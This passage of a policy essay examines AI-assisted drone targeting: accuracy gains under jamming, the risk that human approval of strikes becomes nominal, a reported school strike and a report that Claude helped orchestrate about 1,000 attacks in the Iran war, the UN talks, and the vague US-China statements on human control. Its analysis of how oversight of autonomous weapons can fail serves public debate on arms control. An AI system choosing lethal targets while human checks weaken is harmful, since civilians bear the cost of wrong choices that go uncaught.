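NSPM-11 states, without offering evidence, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The claim is plausible for small drones. When an FPV loses its signal, it crashes with a live warhead somewhere the pilot did not choose. Software that keeps a drone on target after the signal drops would let more of them hit the vehicles their pilots selected. Jakub Jajcay's FPV team in Ukraine hit its target with 43% of sorties and lost 31% to jamming. If half of the jammed drones had hit, the rate would have risen to about 58%, and the team would have needed fewer drones for the same result. A guided drone with a small warhead may also endanger fewer bystanders than a volley of unguided shells.

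All of this concerns accuracy, meaning whether the weapon reaches its chosen target. Accuracy doesn't help if someone chose the wrong target. Early in the Iran war, according to NOTUS, American forces struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility.

Some people expect human supervision to become nominal because there will be too many drones to supervise. An opinion article in Defense One calls human approval "a mathematical impossibility" when the military directs thousands of autonomous systems at once. The table above supports this for a few operators who approve attacks one at a time during a raid. "Impossibility" is too strong as a general claim, since an army could assign more operators, launch fewer drones at once or approve a specific group of targets in advance. But each of these measures gives up some of the speed or staff savings that the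 military wants from autonomy, and commanders under pressure will be tempted to skip them.

Some evidence from combat suggests that supervision can fail even at much lower ratios of weapons to operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, although trained crews were supervising the missiles. The crews had little time and trusted the system's output. An operator with 50 drones would have less time for each decision and more reason to trust the software.

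The Iran war offers weaker evidence. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on those attacks simultaneously, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school.

AI could well make individual strikes more accurate while making wrong choices of target harder to catch. Which effect matters more depends on how often the software picks the wrong target and how often operators overrule it. The Pentagon publishes neither rate, but the records and incident register in the Senate's draft would help to supply them. If operators approved all of a thousand proposed targets, for instance, either the software would be extraordinarily good at choosing targets or the operators' approval would be a very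 weak check on it.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 statements

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The talks require consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

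Resolutions are easier to pass in the UN General Assembly because it votes by majority, but they are not binding. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security site, reported in April 2026 that 156 states had backed a resolution expressing deep concern about an autonomous arms race. The United States declined to support it, citing the need to keep its technological lead over China and Russia. Without US support, even a majority that large can't limit what the Pentagon buys, though it can set an expectation.

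After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump said only that the two sides needed some "joint guardrails".

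These statements would allow almost everything the Pentagon plans. A person who launches a hundred drones into an area and lets them find their own targets is "involved" in the decision. A useful agreement would have to specify whether a person must choose each target, how many drones one operator may supervise, and what a drone must do when it loses contact. Verifying it would be harder than counting missiles, because drones that look identical can run different software, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect its software.
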